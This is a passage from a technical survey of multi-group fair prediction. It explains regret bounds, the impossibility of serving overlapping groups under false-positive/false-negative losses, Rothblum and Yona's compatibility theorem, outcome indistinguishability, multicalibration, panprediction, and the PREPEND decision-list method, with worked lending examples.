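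| Group | Members | Loss of best linear rule for the group | Regret with one regression | Regret with one learner per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 274 | 0.90 | 5.06 | 1.47 |
| Obese people | 707 | 3.65 | 3.42 | 1.25 |
| Women | 662 | 5.88 | 0.59 | −1.57 |
| Underweight people | 20 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Everyone | 1,338 | 12.10 | 1.13 | −3.43 |

Total loss fell by about a third, and by 60% for smokers. Regret is negative for women and for the whole population because the method combines linear rules where groups overlap, and the combination can fit better than any one linear rule. The loss for smokers, a group of only 274, was still 2.6 times that of their best rule. Sorting the people by age, so that the population changed over time, gave similar results.

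On census data about the incomes of 49,531 people, the gain was much smaller, about 2% of total loss. Acharya and colleagues suggest that the best rules for the groups were similar, so one regression predicted nearly as well as the algorithm. Regret for the smallest racial group, with 406 members, fell only from 3.28 to 3.21.

Groups still have an incentive to hide rules under this method. In the example with groups E and S, the learner for E would settle on E's rule, which has the lowest total loss over everyone. Only that learner is awake for people outside S, so the lender would use E's rule for all of them. If E hid its rule, the learner would have to use the lender's rule, and the loss on people outside S would fall to zero.

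The method also still lists the groups, which may be impossible if they include, for instance, every group that a weighted sum of attributes can pick out. Deng, Hsu and Liu (2024), in *Group-wise oracle-efficient algorithms for online multi-group learning*, avoid listing either rules or groups. They assume a subroutine, called an oracle, that can search past cases for the pair of a group and a rule with the largest regret. Their algorithm uses it in every round:

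1. It adds randomly generated fake cases to the record and calls the oracle. It does this many times with new fake cases, which produces a sample of groups with strong complaints and the rules behind them.
2. When an applicant arrives, it considers each possible outcome and works out the average regret against the sampled pairs. It then chooses the odds of predicting repayment that make the worse of the two averages as low as possible.
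3. It adds the true outcome to the record.

The random cases stop the algorithm from reacting too sharply to any one applicant. Even without groups, no efficient algorithm of this kind can have low regret against an opponent who chooses every applicant freely. Deng and colleagues therefore limit the opponent, who can still choose outcomes freely and set the odds of drawing each kind of applicant, but can't make any kind more than 1/σ times as likely as in a reference population. Regret on every group is then of order √(d × T × log T / σ), where d measures the complexity of the rules and groups. If σ is 1, applicants are independent draws from the reference population. As σ approaches 0, the opponent becomes unrestricted and the bound becomes useless.

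The lender must also be able to draw as many examples as it needs from the reference population. Without such examples, Deng and colleagues' method for independent applicants has regret of order T^(2/3). Okoroafor reduces this to about √T by adding random noise to the record of past applicants instead of inventing new applicants.

Both of these √T bounds depend on the size of the whole population. Ignoring the other factors, a group of 10,000 among a million applicants gets a bound of 1,000, whereas the method of Blum and Lykouris, which lists every group and rule, gives it a bound of 100. Deng and colleagues give a bound that depends mainly on T(g) when the numbers of rules and groups are finite and the lender knows in advance every person who might apply, though not the order. With n such people, the bound is of order √T(g) × n^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. They leave open whether an efficient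 algorithm can achieve regret that depends on a small group's own size when there are infinitely many rules and groups.

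## When one predictor can serve every group: the impossibility result and the Rothblum-Yona theorem

The method of Blum and Lykouris needs a decomposable loss, so it doesn't cover averages of false positive and false negative rates. They prove that no method could always succeed with such averages, using an example in which the best predictions for two overlapping groups conflict. Rothblum and Yona ask which losses never cause such a conflict and show how to learn a predictor for those losses from past cases.

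### Two groups that want opposite guesses

Suppose groups U and V have 100 members each, and 20 people belong to both. The 80 people only in U all have the label 1, and the 80 only in V all have the label 0. The labels of the 20 shared people are fair coin flips that their features don't help to predict, so on average ten are 1s and ten are 0s. Each group's loss is the average of its false positive rate and false negative rate.

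U's best rule guesses 1 for the 80 people who belong only to U and 0 for the shared people. It makes no false positives and misses 10 of the 90 people in U whose outcome is 1, so its loss is (0 + 1/9)/2, or 1/18. V's best rule guesses 0 for the 80 people who belong only to V and 1 for the shared people. It is wrong about 10 of the 90 people in V whose outcome is 0, so its loss is also 1/18.

A single predictor has to guess something for the shared people. Suppose it guesses 1 for them with probability p and makes no mistakes about anybody else:

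| | Group U | Group V |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | p | p/9 |
| False negative rate | (1 − p)/9 | 1 − p |
| Loss | (1 + 8p)/18 | (9 − 8p)/18 |

The two losses add up to 10/18 whatever p is, so one group always has a loss of at least 5/18, or about 28%. This is five times the loss of that group's own best rule. Mistakes about the other 160 people could only add to the losses. More data wouldn't help, because the labels of the shared people are random.

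The conflict arises because the same mistake affects the two groups' losses differently. All ten of U's 0s are shared people, so one false positive among them adds 1/10 to U's false positive rate, while one false negative adds only 1/90 to its false negative rate. A false positive therefore adds nine times as much to U's loss as a false negative, and for V it is the other way round. Even if 14 of the 20 shared people had the label 1, U would have a lower loss if the predictor guessed 0 for all of them (about 7%) than if it guessed 1 (50%).

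The result also holds for many unequal weightings of the false positive and false negative rates. With a 20% overlap, the best guess for people in the overlap is different for U and V whenever the false positive rate has between 10% and 90% of the weight, and a smaller overlap widens that range. If each group's loss is the larger of its two rates, one group always has a loss of at least 1/2, although its own best rule has a loss of at most 1/9. A loss that counts only false positives causes no conflict, but a predictor can minimise it by guessing 0 for everybody.

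Under the 0-1 loss the conflict disappears, because each mistake about a shared person adds 1/100 to the error rate of both groups. The predictor is wrong about ten of the 20 shared people on average, so U and V each have an error rate of 10% whatever p is, and no rule does better for either group. If 14 of the shared people had the label 1, guessing 1 for all 20 would be best for both groups.

### Losses that never cause a conflict

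Rothblum and Yona define a loss as any function that takes a group of people, their labels and the predictions for them, and gives a number between 0 and 1. The loss can depend on the make-up of the group but not on anyone outside it.

They call a loss compatible if, for every population, benchmark class, collection of groups and tolerance ε above 0, there is a predictor f such that

L(f | g) ≤ (minimum over h in H of L(h | g)) + ε, for every group g.

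Compatibility is only about whether such a predictor exists. Finding it from data is a separate problem.

Every decomposable loss is compatible. If we knew each person's true probability of having label 1, we could choose the prediction that minimizes that person's expected loss. Because a group's loss is the average over its members, no other predictor could do better on any group, even when groups overlap.

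A loss can be compatible without being decomposable, and calibration error is an example. To measure it, we sort a group's members by the probability the predictor gave them, compare each probability with the share of 1s among the people who received it, and average the gaps. Suppose half of a group's members always repay their loans and the other half never do. A predictor that gives everybody 50% has no calibration error. If the lender changes the prediction for the reliable half to 100%, the calibration error rises to 25%, because nobody who still has a prediction of 50% repays. The effect of one person's prediction depends on who else received the same one, so calibration error isn't decomposable. It is compatible because a predictor that gives everybody their true chance has no calibration error on any group.

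Rothblum and Yona use two more definitions to describe compatible losses more generally. Suppose everyone in a group has the same features, x, and the same chance, z, of having the label 1.

- A loss is unambiguous if exactly one prediction has the lowest loss for every such group. Under squared loss, this prediction is z. Under the 0-1 loss it is the more likely label, with a tie when z is exactly 50%, which Rothblum and Yona break in favour of 1.
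- A loss is f-proper if there is a function f(x, z) such that giving each person the prediction f(x, z) has the lowest possible loss in every population.

Under an f-proper loss, the best prediction for a person, f(x, z), depends only on that person's features x and their chance z of the outcome, not on how common other kinds of people are or what the predictor guesses for them. For squared loss and calibration error, f(x, z) is z. For the 0-1 loss, it is 1 when z is at least 50% and 0 otherwise.

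### The proof that compatible losses are f-proper

Rothblum and Yona prove that every loss that is both compatible and unambiguous is f-proper. The proof applies the compatibility requirement to some very small groups and one very large one:

1. For each x and z, consider the group of people who all have features x and chance z. Because the loss is unambiguous, one prediction is best for this group. Let f(x, z) be that prediction.
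2. Take any population, and let h₀ be the predictor that gives each person f(x, z). Suppose, for contradiction, that another predictor, h₁, has a lower loss on the whole population.
3. Let the benchmark class contain h₀ and h₁. Let the groups be the whole population and, for each x that occurs in it, the people with features x.
4. Because the loss is compatible, some predictor comes within ε of the best rule on all these groups at once, however small ε is. In the group of people with features x, only the prediction f(x, z) has the lowest loss. If ε is small enough, the predictor must therefore agree with h₀ about everybody.
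5. On the whole population, h₀ has a higher loss than h₁. If ε is smaller than the difference, a predictor that agrees with h₀ fails the requirement there. This contradicts compatibility, so h₁ can't exist and h₀ is the best predictor for the population.

The fourth step is exact if there are finitely many kinds of people and finitely many possible predictions, such as whole percentages. If predictions can be any probability, the step also requires the loss to change continuously with the predictions.

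The converse is simpler and doesn't need the loss to be unambiguous. If a loss is f-proper, we can give everybody the prediction f(x, z). Each group is itself a population whose members have the same features and chances as before, so these predictions have the lowest possible loss on every group. In the example with U and V, no such function exists, because a person in both groups with a 50% chance should get a 0 when the population is U and a 1 when it is V.

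### Accuracy combined with equal treatment of similar people

Rothblum and Yona also give an incompatible loss that has nothing to do with false positive rates. It combines the 0-1 loss with individual fairness, the principle that a predictor should treat similar people alike. A designer first decides which people count as identical for the task. The loss on a group is then

a × (chance that two randomly drawn members count as identical but get different guesses) + b × (error rate).

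Their population has three kinds of people:

| Kind | Share of population | Groups | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | S only | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | S and T | 1 |
| 3 | 10% | T only | 1 |

The designer considers kinds 1 and 2 identical, although their labels differ. The benchmark class contains only "always guess 0" and "always guess 1". Rothblum and Yona let a be much larger than b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, and a correct guess for kind 3, the losses are:

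| Guess for kind 1 | Guess for kind 2 | Loss on S | Loss on T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.178 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.089 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.278 | 0.05 |

"Always guess 0" is the best rule for S, because kind 1 makes up eight-ninths of the group and a different guess for kind 2 would treat identical people differently. "Always guess 1" is perfect for T. If the tolerance is less than 0.05, the predictor must guess 1 for kind 2 to meet it on T, and then its loss on S is at least 0.078 above the lowest achievable. Choosing among the rows at random doesn't solve the problem, because at least one group's excess risk is always 0.03 or more.

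Each part of this loss would be compatible on its own. Predicting the true labels gives every group an error rate of zero, and giving everyone the same guess means identical people are never treated differently. Adding the two parts together creates the conflict, because the best guess for kind 2 then depends on who else is in the group.

False positive rates are hard to estimate, but this example rules that out as the explanation of the earlier conflict. To see the difficulty, suppose a million kinds of people are equally common and only one kind has the label 0. A predictor that always guesses 1 has a false positive rate of 100%, but a sample that misses that kind contains no false positives. A designer would need about three million examples to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and more if there were more kinds. Rothblum and Yona say that a loss has uniform convergence if some sample size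 is enough to estimate it for every rule in a finite class, whatever the population. The combined loss has this property but is still incompatible.

| Loss | Decomposable | Uniform convergence | Compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 loss, squared loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calibration error | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy combined with individual fairness | No | Yes | No |
| Average of false positive and false negative rates | No | No | No |

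Rothblum and Yona call their characterisation partial because the proof covers only unambiguous losses. An ambiguous loss can be compatible without being f-proper. As an artificial example, suppose there are two kinds of people. Any prediction is perfect for a group that contains only one kind. For the group that contains both, which is everybody, the only perfect prediction is 1 for everyone if the first kind is more common, and 0 for everyone otherwise. One predictor can always be perfect for every group, since only the group of everybody restricts the predictions. But the right prediction for a person depends on how common the other kind is, so no function f exists.

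Rothblum and Yona argue that the losses people use in practice are unambiguous, including weighted averages of false positive and false negative rates, but the equal average is an exception. If everyone in a group has identical features but both labels occur, guessing 1 with probability p gives a false positive rate of p and a false negative rate of 1 − p, so the average is 1/2 for every p. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the equal average, and we know that this loss is incompatible only because of Blum and Lykouris's example.

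### Simulated outcomes that pass for real ones

For an f-proper loss, the best predictor for every group uses each person's true chance. A lender usually can't learn these chances, because it sees one outcome for each applicant, and if the records are detailed, there may be no two applicants with the same features. Somebody who repaid may have had a 60% or a 100% chance of doing so.

Rothblum and Yona's learning method needs only a weaker guarantee from Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*. Take a predictor, p, that gives each person a probability. We can use it to simulate outcomes, by drawing a 1 for each person with probability p(x) and a 0 otherwise. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if no test from a chosen collection can tell the simulated outcomes from the real ones. A test A looks at a person's features, outcome and prediction, and either accepts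 or rejects. The requirement is that

|Pr(A accepts with the real outcome) − Pr(A accepts with the simulated outcome)| ≤ τ, for every test A.

Dwork and colleagues give the example of a medical board auditing a program that predicts whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with either the actual outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's predictions. If the files pass its tests equally often in both cases, the board has no evidence against the program.

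The probabilities may still be far from the truth. Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no test the board could run would tell them apart. A program that assigns every patient a 50% chance of survival passes the audit, although it is wrong about each one.

Dwork and colleagues' method for building such a predictor starts by giving everybody 50%. It then repeats two steps until no test has a gap larger than τ:

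1. Find a test A whose chance of accepting differs by more than τ between real and simulated outcomes. Let Δ be the chance with real outcomes minus the chance with simulated outcomes.
2. Add (Δ/2) × (A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)) to each person's probability, and keep the result between 0 and 1. Here A(x, 1) is 1 if the test accepts the person with an outcome of 1, and 0 if it doesn't.

In the lending example, 80% of applicants are in group A and 75% of those repay. The test accepts members of group A who repay, and τ is 0.05. When the prediction is 50% for everyone, the test accepts 60% of real cases and 40% of simulated ones, so Δ is 0.2. The method raises the prediction for group A by half of Δ, to 60%, which reduces Δ to 0.12. Two more updates raise the prediction to 66% and then 69.6%. By then Δ is about 0.043, which is below τ, so the method stops.

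The number of updates is limited because each one brings the predictions closer to the true chances. The average squared distance between the two is at most 1/4 at the start, and each update reduces it by at least 3τ²/4. The method therefore makes at most 1/(3τ²) updates, or 133 when τ is 0.05, however many tests there are. It does not use the true chances, which appear only in the proof.

Suppose a test uses the outcomes of k people, and its chance of acceptance differs by Δ between real and simulated outcomes. If we replace the real outcomes with simulated ones, one person at a time, the k changes in that chance add up to Δ. At least one change is Δ/k or more, so some test on one person has a difference of at least Δ/k.

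Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access to a predictor: a test may see no predictions, only the prediction for the person in question, the prediction for anyone it queries, or the predictor's code. Rothblum and Yona need only the second level, where the predictor is about 1/τ² times as large as the tests. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, tests that can query anyone sometimes require a vastly larger predictor, because they can detect many more flaws. Dwork and colleagues argue from this that courts' auditors should be able to query a risk-assessment program, not only read its past predictions.

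### One test for each group and rule

Rothblum and Yona turn the problem of predicting well for every group into a problem of passing tests. Given an f-proper loss with uniform convergence, their method creates one test for each pair of a group g and a rule h in the benchmark class. The test for this pair works as follows:

1. Take a sample of k people, with their features, outcomes and probabilities p(x), and keep only the members of g.
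2. Convert each member's probability into a prediction with f. Under the 0-1 loss, for example, this means guessing 1 if p(x) is at least 50%.
3. Measure the loss of these predictions on the members of g, and the loss of h on the same people.
4. Accept if the first loss is less than the second plus ε/2.

The method then learns a predictor p that is outcome indistinguishable for all these tests, and it uses f(x, p(x)) as the final prediction for each person.

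The proof that passing the tests guarantees low excess risk relies on the test almost always accepting simulated outcomes. When outcomes are simulated, p(x) is each person's true chance of a 1. Because the loss is f-proper, the final predictions then have the lowest possible loss on every group, so their loss is no higher than that of h. The sample is large enough to measure each loss to within ε/4, so sampling error rarely makes the test reject.

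Because p is outcome indistinguishable, the test must accept real outcomes almost as often. When the test accepts, the measured loss of the final predictions on g is at most ε/2 above that of h. Each of the two measurements may be off by up to ε/4, so the true loss is at most ε above that of h. This bound holds for every group at once and every rule in H, including the best one for each group, with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ.

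In the lending example, the lender fails the test on group B. Its predictor p gives every member of B a 60% chance of repaying, so it approves all of them. With simulated outcomes, 40% of the members default, so the lender is wrong about 40%. Rule 2 approves 40% of B, and the simulated outcomes are independent of its decisions, so it is wrong about 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 52%, and the test accepts. With real outcomes, half of B defaults, so the lender is wrong about 50%. Rule 2 is wrong about only 20%, so the test rejects. To pass, the lender needs probabilities that reflect whatever information makes rule 2 accurate about who will repay.

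This proves that every compatible, unambiguous loss with uniform convergence is learnable, meaning that a finite amount of data is enough to find a good predictor. The proof also covers calibration error, for which the mixture of experts in Blum and Lykouris fails because a mixture can be miscalibrated even if each expert is well calibrated on its own group.

The guarantee covers only the groups and rules that the designer has listed, and each group must make up at least a share γ of the population. The number of examples needed is proportional to log(|G| × |H|)/(γδ⁴), where |G| and |H| are the numbers of groups and rules. With 1,000 rules, going from 100 groups to 10,000 raises the number of examples by only 40%, but the factor 1/δ⁴ is 160,000 when δ is 5%. The result is best read as a proof that learning is possible. Later work, including that of Tosh and Hsu, has given tighter bounds on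 the data needed.

### Calibrated probabilities

A predictor can be well calibrated on a group and still have high excess risk there under the 0-1 loss. Half of group B repays, so a predictor that gives every member 50% is perfectly calibrated on B. But it doesn't help decide which members should get a loan, and its error rate is 50%, compared with 20% for rule 2.

The solution is to require calibration on smaller groups too. In 2018, Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum introduced multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies at every predicted value within every group in a large collection. Dwork and colleagues show that multicalibration is equivalent to outcome indistinguishability for tests that see the prediction, because satisfying either one guarantees the other for a closely related collection of groups or tests. A typical test accepts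 people who belong to group g, received the prediction v and have the label 1.

Suppose the collection includes, as separate groups, the members of B whom rule 2 approves and those it refuses. Among the approved members who received the prediction v, a share v repay, so rule 2 is wrong about a share 1 − v. If the lender approves people with a prediction of at least 50% and refuses everyone else, it is wrong about a share equal to the smaller of v and 1 − v. Among the refused members who received the prediction v, rule 2 is wrong about a share v, and the lender is again wrong about the smaller share. The lender therefore does at least as well as rule 2 at every predicted value, and so on B as a whole. If the collection divides every group in this way by every rule in H, the lender meets per-group optimality.

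*Omnipredictors* (2021) proves a more general result for the whole population. One multicalibrated predictor can compete with the best rule in a class under many losses at once, because the designer can choose the loss after training. For each loss, we turn the probability p into the decision v that minimises

p × loss(v, 1) + (1 − p) × loss(v, 0).

The same probabilities then work for all three cut-offs from the earlier loan example: 80% for the lender's profit, 67% for the borrowers' credit scores and 50% for the 0-1 loss.

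This does not require full multicalibration. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) reports that, for the 0-1 loss, ordinary calibration combined with multiaccuracy is enough. Multiaccuracy requires only that the average prediction match the average outcome on each set in the collection. In group B, rule 2 approves 80 people, of whom 70 repay, and refuses 120, of whom 30 repay. Multiaccuracy would require an average prediction of 87.5% for those it approves and 25% for those it refuses. The predictor that gives everyone 50% does not meet this requirement, although it is calibrated on B.

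### Panprediction

Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, extend omniprediction from one population to many overlapping groups. A hospital might use one estimate of each patient's risk for several purposes. A doctor in intensive care who has to act quickly may care about the 0-1 loss, an actuary may care about squared loss, and each may be interested in different patients. A panpredictor is a single probability predictor p such that, for every loss in a large collection and every group g,

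L(decisions based on p | g) ≤ (minimum over h in H of L(h | g)) + ε/√P(g),

where P(g) is the group's share of the population. The tolerance is 2ε for a group that makes up a quarter of the population and 10ε for one that makes up 1%. The losses must be averages over people, and the loss for each label can't go up and down too much as the prediction moves from 0 to 1. The 0-1 loss and squared loss both qualify.

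The proof uses simulated outcomes in much the same way as that of Rothblum and Yona. With outcomes drawn from p, the decisions based on p are at least as good as any rule's. To carry this over to real outcomes, two averages must stay roughly the same on every group when real outcomes replace simulated ones:

- the loss of the decisions based on p;
- the loss of each rule h in H.

*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced these two conditions for a single population. In both cases, the change in the average loss is the average of

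(y − p(x)) × (loss(v, 1) − loss(v, 0)),

where y is the real label and v is the decision or the rule's guess. It is small if the errors y − p(x) cancel out among people who received similar decisions, and also among people for whom h makes similar guesses.

Balakrishnan and colleagues obtain both conditions from a property called step calibration. Calibration compares predictions with outcomes among people who received exactly the prediction v, which can leave few people at each value. Step calibration instead compares them among all members of g with p(x) ≤ v and h(x) ≤ w. For every v, w, rule h and group g, the average of y − p(x) over the group, counting everyone else in the group as zero, must be within ε/√P(g) of zero. This gives both conditions because the loss difference in the formula above can be built up from step functions, each of which changes value at a single threshold.

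If p is a panpredictor, then on every group, guessing 1 whenever p(x) is at least 50% comes within the tolerance of the best yes-or-no rule in H for that group. The cut-off is the same for everybody, whereas lenders usually need separate cut-offs to equalise errors. Error rates can still differ between groups, as they did in the earlier example of a lender that knew every applicant's true chances and used one cut-off.

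Panprediction doesn't remove the conflict between U and V, whose loss isn't an average over people. A prediction of 50% is correct for the shared people in both groups, but the best decision for them differs. Given the labels in each group, the best rule for U is to guess 1 only for people with a chance above 90%, while the best cut-off for V is 10%. The shared people fall between the two cut-offs, and each of them can receive only one decision.

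### Lotteries and fixed predictions

Originally, the panprediction methods that needed the least data produced a lottery over predictors, so two people with identical features could get different predictions, and an auditor might be unable to reproduce a decision. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave a method for learning a fixed panpredictor, but it needed more data, and they left open whether the extra data was necessary.

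Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, proved that the lottery isn't necessary. The obvious way to remove it, drawing once for each combination of features and keeping the result, can fail. In their example, the population is split equally between two kinds of people, one always with the label 0 and the other always with the label 1. The lottery gives the first kind a prediction of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and it does the reverse for the second kind. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the people who receive the prediction 1/3 have the label 1, as do two-thirds of those who receive 2/3. But if each kind gets a fixed prediction of 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

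The problem arises only when many people share the same combination of features. If everyone's features are different, drawing the lottery in advance makes no practical difference, because the errors average out over many people. Noarov and Roth use part of the data to estimate a range for the true chance of the outcome for each combination. The range is narrow for combinations that appear often and runs from 0 to 1 for those that appear once or not at all. They train a lottery that can choose only predictions in or very near these ranges, and then fix its draws. In the example, each kind makes up half of the data, so one range is close to 0, the other is close to 1, and the predictions are nearly correct.

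They show that this produces fixed panpredictors from about as much data as lotteries need, when the classes of groups and rules are finite and the learner knows each group's share of the population. A second version of the method also removes the randomness from training, so the same data always produce the same predictor, but the proof doesn't provide a fast way to compute it.

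## How much data and computation it takes

Rothblum and Yona prove that a finite amount of data is enough to predict well for every group, but the amount their proof requires is enormous. Tosh and Hsu calculate that, for losses that average over people, it grows in proportion to 1/(ε⁸δ⁴γ), ignoring logarithmic factors. As before, ε is the tolerance, γ is the smallest group's share of the population, and δ is the chance of failure. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a smallest group of 10%, 1/(ε⁸γ) is 256 billion, which must then be multiplied by 1/δ⁴. Tosh and Hsu give two methods that need far less data. One builds a simple list of exceptions, and the other runs a sleeping-experts algorithm on past cases.

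### Adding exceptions to a rule

The list method, PREPEND, predicts with a decision list, which is a sequence of pairs of a group and a rule, with a default rule at the end. To predict for a person, we read the list from the top and use the rule paired with the first group that includes them. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth independently developed the same method in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) and called it ListUpdate. They use it to correct a deployed model when outsiders find a group for which it predicts badly.

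PREPEND starts with the rule that has the lowest error on all past cases and repeats three steps:

1. For every group g and rule h, compare the current list's error on g with the error of h on g.
2. Find the pair for which h beats the list by the most, after subtracting the tolerance for that group. If no rule beats the list by at least the tolerance, stop.
3. Otherwise, put that pair at the top of the list.

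Suppose we have 100 past cases, two groups, g₁ and g₂, and three rules. The rules make these numbers of mistakes:

| Rule | In neither group (40 people) | Only in g₁ (20) | Only in g₂ (20) | In both (20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 34 |
| h₁ | 20 | 2 | 12 | 8 | 42 |
| h₂ | 20 | 12 | 2 | 4 | 38 |

Each group has 40 members. The best rule for g₁ is h₁, which is wrong about 10 of them, or 25%. The best rule for g₂ is h₂, which is wrong about 6, or 15%. With a tolerance of 5 points, PREPEND runs as follows:

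| Pair added to the top | Total mistakes | Error on g₁ | Error on g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (h₀ for everybody) | 34 | 50% | 50% |
| h₂ for g₂ | 20 | 35% | 15% |
| h₁ for g₁ | 16 | 25% | 25% |
| h₂ for g₂ | 12 | 15% | 15% |

At the start, h₂ beats the list by 35 points on g₂ and h₁ beats it by 25 points on g₁, so PREPEND adds h₂ for g₂. It then adds h₁ for g₁, where the gap is now 10 points. The list now uses h₁ for people who belong to both groups, although h₂ is more accurate for them. The error on g₂ rises to 25%, 10 points above h₂'s error, so PREPEND puts h₂ for g₂ at the top again. No rule now beats the list on either group, so PREPEND stops. The list is more accurate on g₁ than any single rule because it uses h₁ for people only in g₁ and h₂ for people in both groups.

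PREPEND always stops, because each round lowers the overall error. Adding a pair changes the predictions for only one group and lowers that group's error by at least the tolerance, so the overall error falls by at least the tolerance times the group's share of the cases. In the example this is 5% of 40%, or 2 mistakes in 100. The example starts with 34 mistakes in 100 and can't go below zero, so PREPEND must stop within 17 rounds, and it took three. In general, the number of rounds is at most the starting error divided by εγ. When PREPEND stops, no rule beats the list by the tolerance or more for any group in the past cases, so no group has a witness against the list there.

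Every round lowers the overall error but can raise the error of a group that an earlier round helped, as happened to g₂. PREPEND corrects this only if some rule in H then beats the list for that group by at least the tolerance. Globus-Harris and colleagues wanted a stronger guarantee for people who report a problem. In a second version of their method, the list can send a group back to an earlier version of the whole predictor, so once the method accepts an improvement for a group, that group's error never rises by much.

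It might seem easier to work out the right order of groups at the start from the size of each group and the error of each rule on it. Tosh and Hsu prove that no such formula always works. In the example, suppose instead that the three rules make these mistakes:

| Rule | In neither group | Only in g₁ | Only in g₂ | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₀ | 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| h₁ | 20 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
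| h₂ | 20 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Every rule has the same error on each group as in the original example. But a list that uses h₂ for people in both groups now has an error of at least 40% on g₁, compared with 25% for h₁. In the original example, any list that doesn't use h₂ for these people has an error of at least 25% on g₂, compared with 15% for h₂. No single list is within 5 points of the best rule for each group in both examples, so we need to know how the rules perform on people in both groups.

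### How much data a list needs

A list that does well on past cases may do worse on new people, and longer lists make this more likely. With T exceptions, there are at most |G|^T × |H|^(T+1) different lists, where |G| and |H| are the numbers of groups and rules. For the past cases to give a reliable estimate of the error of all these lists on a group with n(g) examples, the margin for error has to be about

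√(T × log(|G| × |H|) / n(g)).

The proof that PREPEND stops bounds T by 1/(εγ). If we set the margin equal to ε and leave out the logarithm, the smallest group needs 1/(ε³γ) examples. That group makes up a share γ of the data, so the whole sample must have about 1/(ε³γ²) examples. For a tolerance of 5 percentage points and a smallest group with 10% of the data, this is 800,000 examples.

A better bound is available when there are few groups. If a group appears in the list more than once, only its highest entry has any effect, like the second copy of h₂ for g₂ in the example. The list therefore never needs more than |G| exceptions, and about |G|/(ε²γ) examples are enough. That is 40,000 examples for ten groups and 800,000 for 200.

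### Treating past cases as if they arrived one at a time

The other method of Tosh and Hsu adapts the approach of Blum and Lykouris, who make a copy of every rule for every group and wake it only when a member of that group arrives. With a fixed sample, the method has three steps:

1. Put the past cases in some order and run a sleeping-experts algorithm on them, as if the people were arriving one by one.
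2. Save the weights that the algorithm had before each case. With n cases, this gives n predictors.
3. For a new person, choose one of the n predictors at random, and then choose one of the awake copies with odds in proportion to its weight.

The algorithm settles each saved predictor before it sees the next case, so that case tests the predictor in the same way as a new person would. The average risk of the n predictors on a group is therefore close to the algorithm's average loss on members of that group during the run. The regret guarantee limits how far this loss can exceed that of the group's best rule. With high probability, the excess risk on every group g is at most of order

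√(log(|G| × |H|) / n(g)).

If the lender cared about only one group, choosing the rule that did best on that group's past cases would give an excess risk of order √(log|H| / n(g)). Serving all the other groups as well adds only log|G| to the numerator, and Sun and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this extra term in general. Their procedure is also simpler than that of Tosh and Hsu, who use half of the sample to estimate the group sizes needed to set the algorithm's step sizes. Sun and colleagues' algorithm adjusts itself, so all of the data can go into training.

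This method needs about 1/(ε²γ) examples, or 4,000 where PREPEND needs 800,000. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they are useful for comparing methods but not for planning a study. With 1,000 rules and 100 groups, the logarithmic factor alone multiplies both figures by about 11.5.

This method needs less data but is more complicated. Its predictor chooses at random among thousands of other predictors, each of which also chooses at random, and the algorithm has to keep 100,000 weights in this case. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* questions whether a practical implementation exists. If there are infinitely many rules, Tosh and Hsu suggest using half of the data to find a good rule for each group and running the method on the other half with only those rules. This still requires a list of the groups.

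### Groups arranged in a tree

*Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* shows how to learn a simple, fixed predictor from about as little data as the lottery needs, but only when the groups form a hierarchy, meaning that for any two groups, either they are disjoint or one contains the other. For example, we might divide the U.S. population by state, then by race within each state, and then by sex.

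The method starts with the best rule for everybody and works down one level of groups at a time. For each group, it compares the predictor inherited from the level above with the group's own best rule. If the group's own rule is better by more than the tolerance, the method switches to it. Otherwise the group keeps the inherited predictor, which is safer for small groups because it is based on more data.

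Groups on the same level have no members in common, so the switches can't conflict. A switch also lowers the error in every larger group that contains the group where it is made. The problem that arose in PREPEND with g₁ and g₂ therefore can't occur.

The restriction to hierarchies rules out many collections of groups that matter for fairness. The tree above contains women of each race in Texas, but not all women in Texas or all women in the country. Changing the order of the divisions adds some groups and removes others.

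### Searching for the right group and rule

PREPEND doesn't need to keep a weight for every pair, but in each round it must find the pair with the largest gap. When there are too many pairs to list, researchers again assume that the method can call an oracle, and they study how many examples and oracle calls are enough. An ERM oracle finds the best member of a class on given data.

Okoroafor's method uses an oracle that searches over pairs of a group and a rule. It needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² examples, up to logarithms, where d_G and d_H are the VC dimensions of the groups and the rules. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the largest number of people for whom the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For linear rules with d features, it is d + 1.

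Like the online algorithm of Deng and colleagues, the method goes through the cases one at a time. It calls the oracle many times to collect pairs of a group and a rule, where the rule did better than the learner on earlier cases. For each new person, the learner randomly picks a collected pair whose group includes that person and follows its rule.

Suppose three of the collected pairs have groups that include an applicant, and two of their rules predict repayment. The learner then predicts repayment with probability 2/3. Its expected loss equals the average loss of the three rules, which is 1/3 if the applicant repays and 2/3 if the applicant defaults. The collected pairs therefore cannot beat the learner on average. The way the method collects the pairs guarantees that they do almost as well against the learner as the best single pair would have done in hindsight, so no pair can beat the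 learner by much. The final predictor picks one of the learner's successive predictors at random, as in the sleeping-experts method.

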